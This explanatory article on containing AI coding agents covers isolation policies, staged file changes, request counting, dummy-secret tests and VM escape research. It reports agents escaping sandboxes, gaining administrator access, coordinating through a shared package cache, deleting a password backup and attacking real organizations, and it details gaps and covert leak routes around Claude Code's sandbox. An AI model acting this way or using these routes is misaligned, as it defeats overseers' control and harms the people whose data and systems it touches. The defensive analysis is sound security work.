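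Under Meta's 2025 "Rule of Two", an agent should have at most two of these three properties in any one session: it processes untrusted input, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate outward. A job that requires all three needs supervision by a person or some other reliable check.

The bug-fixing agent has all three. It can read private code and a token, it reads web pages that strangers may have written, and it can contact three domains.

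An agent that obeys the rule can still do harm. An agent that reads strangers' pages and edits files, but has no private data to leak, could delete those files because a page told it to. The phishing exercise would arguably not have broken the rule either, because the harmful instructions came from the user, not from outside content.

When a job needs all three abilities, the developer can split it between two agents. One reads the web without access to the project and returns short structured answers to the other, which has the project but no network access. Anthropic warns that this gives attackers a new opening if the second agent trusts those answers more than it would trust the original page. The second agent can also leak private code by hiding it in the questions it sends to the first. The harness therefore has to restrict messages in both directions.

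After the result of zero in 720, an Anthropic employee wrote that the company should have called its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison replied that he would love to believe it. Rehberger's attack suggests that separating the abilities is still worth the effort.

### Changes that can be undone

A sandbox that lets an agent write to project files also lets it damage them. Zhong and colleagues, who reviewed 290 misuse reports across 13 agent frameworks, built a file system called YoloFS to address this problem. According to Rashidi, they argue that users usually have to choose between unrestricted file access and constant requests for approval. YoloFS stages the agent's changes so they can be reviewed before they reach the real files, and it keeps snapshots for correcting mistakes.

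In the tidying scenario described earlier, three of four agents deleted the password backup. A reviewer who noticed the file missing from the proposed result could have saved it, even without predicting that it was at risk.

Saving snapshots can be fast. Rashidi cites DeltaBox, which records only the differences between states and can restore an earlier state in a few milliseconds. Cowork has a simpler option that lets the agent read and write files in a folder but not delete them.

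Staging lets the user discard an agent's changes, but it doesn't help against leaks, because the user can't recall data that has left the machine. It also moves the review to the end of the job, when the user may give a long list of changes no more attention than a long series of approval prompts.

### Counting across requests

The controls described so far could all miss a slow leak in which each step looks harmless. Docker's *17,600 Actions* recommends judging sequences and bursts of activity and comparing them across tools, because thousands of plausible actions can hide an agent that has strayed from its task. To help catch a leak through permitted reads, operators can track the number of different pages requested, the amount of data sent to each site and the number of DNS lookups per day.

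Some products already track how many actions they block and respond to the count. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. This catches an agent that repeatedly tries blocked actions, but it misses one that slowly leaks data through permitted pages, because those requests are never blocked.

A log can't prevent anything unless someone acts on it. Green (2026) recounts in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that a team at OpenAI saw an agent posting to an improvised message board in late May 2026 and did nothing. The company intervened only in early July, when the agents' traffic crashed the service that hosted the board. An automatic stop at a fixed total would be cruder than a good analyst's judgment, but it wouldn't depend on anyone paying attention.

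### When layers fail together

A second control adds little if the first can turn it off. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, so a persuasive hidden instruction or a tired user's click can lead it to run a command outside the sandbox. Permission lists can also turn off the model reviewer, because a command that matches an allow rule runs without review. Auto mode therefore ignores rules broad enough to allow any code to run, such as those for Python, though Anthropic acknowledges that its list of such rules can't be complete.

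Other gaps come from tools that run outside the sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. According to Anthropic's manual, hooks and local servers that give the agent extra tools run with the user's full access. On Windows, shell commands also run outside the sandbox unless the user installs a Linux layer.

Settings can also appear to work while leaving the agent a way around them. In Claude Code, a sandbox rule against reading a file doesn't apply to the built-in file-reading tool, and a list of domains under `allowedDomains` doesn't limit the built-in web-fetching tool.

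Separate sandboxes can fail together if they share something writable. According to Green, agents in OpenAI's isolated environments left instructions for one another in a shared package cache, and those instructions changed what the recipients did.

### Testing the boundary with a dummy secret

A planted fake secret shows which of these gaps exist on a particular machine.

1. Create several random strings that look like access tokens. Put one in the project, one in the home folder and one in an environment variable, so that any copy reveals where it came from.
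2. Try to read each one by every available route: a shell command, the built-in file tool, a test, a hook and any connected server. Include a file that should be readable, because if that fails too, the test itself may be broken.
3. Try to send a fake token to a server you control, then to an approved site under a second account. Check the receiving end as well as the proxy's log.
4. Repeat the test after each update or change of settings.

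*You better put your Agent in a Sandbox* (Merikan, 2026) suggests a quicker version, asking the agent to list every credential it can find without printing the values. Merikan notes that agents usually list only the best-known places even when they can read everything. A short list therefore doesn't prove safety, though a long one is informative. A script that tries to open the planted files is more reliable.

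Dummy strings can also stay as alarms. When Anthropic's staff discussed the working phishing prompt on Slack, someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack, so they added a marker string to the thread to help them notice if an agent picked up the prompt. A search for the string will miss a secret sent out in pieces or encoded. A fake cloud key that alerts its owner when someone tries to use it can catch those thefts too.

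A basic test can reveal that a sandbox isn't isolated. In cybersecurity evaluations in 2026, Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding with a partner. In six of 141,006 runs, Claude attacked real organizations, treating them as part of the exercise. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the incidents to missing controls for outgoing traffic and the mismatch between the prompt and the environment. Trying to load an outside page before the evaluations began would have revealed the problem.

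### The bug-fixing policy, rewritten

The original policy allowed a few commands, every file in the project and three domains. Each row of the table adds one change to the policy and keeps the changes above it.

| Change | Routes that remain | Work the agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| Move the token out of the agent's reach and give it no other credential | Private source code can still leave through all three domains, including under an attacker's account | The agent can't push its fix, so the developer has to |
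| Run every tool in a virtual machine on a copy of the project, and drop the command allowlist there | The same network leaks, a flaw in the virtual machine, and malicious code that the developer later runs on the laptop | Databases, tools and settings on the laptop |
| Install packages and save a copy of the documentation first, then close the network and disable the built-in web tools | Data hidden in the agent's code or in links in its replies | Any package or page missing from the copy |
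| Let a separate fetcher, with no access to the project, supply missing items after a reviewer checks each request against a written scope | A slow leak through the choice of requests, and false information in what comes back | Free browsing, and some harmless requests that the reviewer blocks |
| Hold all changes until the developer has read them and rerun the tests inside the virtual machine | Malicious code that the developer overlooks | Immediate edits to the real project |
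| Count the fetcher's requests across sessions and stop at ten until a person looks | A short secret, or a leak small enough to fit in ten requests | Long research without interruption |

The company that runs the model still receives whatever the agent reads, whichever row the developer stops at.

Saving the documentation in advance protects against slow leaks better than any limit on requests, because the site's owner sees the same download whatever the agent later reads. OpenAI does something similar internally, where Codex gets web pages only from the company's own cache.

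The fetcher partly reopens that route. Each request to a registry with a million packages can encode about 20 bits in the choice of package, so ten requests could carry up to 200 bits, or roughly 25 characters of source code. A leak of that size may be acceptable for code but not for a customer's bank details, which shouldn't be in the project copy anyway.

Few developers will want all six changes for one bug. Moving the token comes first because it takes minutes and protects the secret whose leak could do the most damage. The virtual machine comes next because the agent has to run code that nobody has read. The fetcher is worth building only if the source code is confidential and the agent often needs something new from the web.

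### Can a sandbox hold a capable agent?

The rewritten policy relies heavily on the virtual machine, and in 2026 security researchers disagreed about how far one can be relied on. Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, describes his post as mostly refereeing other people's arguments about this. Many of those arguments stem from the break-in at Hugging Face, which began when OpenAI's agents chained several unknown flaws in their package service. By July 19, the agents also had administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

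Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher whom Willison quotes, thinks people were surprised only because they assumed OpenAI had better sandboxes. He believes that an openly available model from 2025, with suitable software around it, could have done the same in most networks. Green reports that OpenAI rebuilt the affected machine without patching a Linux flaw that had been public for weeks, which gives this view some support. deepy, a forum commenter, argues that breaking through two stacked layers of isolation would be much harder for an agent than finding a bug in a proxy.

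Anthropic's experience points the same way, since the part of its sandboxes that failed was its own custom proxy.

Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) is the strongest evidence against relying on a standard virtual machine. A researcher asked GPT 5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, to escape from one. According to CyberInsider, the agent had to read a dummy secret planted in a file on the host computer. It succeeded three times, first by using recently disclosed flaws in the host's kernel. After a full update, it used flaws whose fixes hadn't yet reached the standard packages. After the researcher rebuilt the virtual machine software from the latest source, it found and used new flaws. Schneier's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) quotes the conclusion that an off-the-shelf virtual machine has "simply too much attack surface."

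The test favored the agent, which had hours to work, could download tools and was explicitly told to escape. A bug-fixing agent with no network and a less specialized model would have a much harder time escaping. Still, the last escape worked against fully updated software, which suggests that late patches were not the only reason for OpenAI's failure.

Green raises a problem that making sandboxes harder to escape wouldn't solve. The agents that exchanged instructions through the package cache didn't need to escape their sandboxes to influence one another. He points out that email, Slack and shared documents could connect personal agents in the same way, which would create all the conditions for a self-spreading attack. An agent that can't exchange any content with the outside is easier to contain, but it can't do most of the work people want from it.

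Deepy adds that stronger isolation doesn't make a model behave better, and worries that OpenAI will treat improved security as enough reason to resume training.

For the bug-fixing job, a patched virtual machine with no secrets and no network is probably enough, because an attacker would have to risk exposing a previously unknown flaw to steal one project's source code. A laboratory testing a model built to find such flaws can't rely on that reasoning. It needs separate hardware, no writable services shared between agents, and people ready to shut the system down when an alarm goes off.
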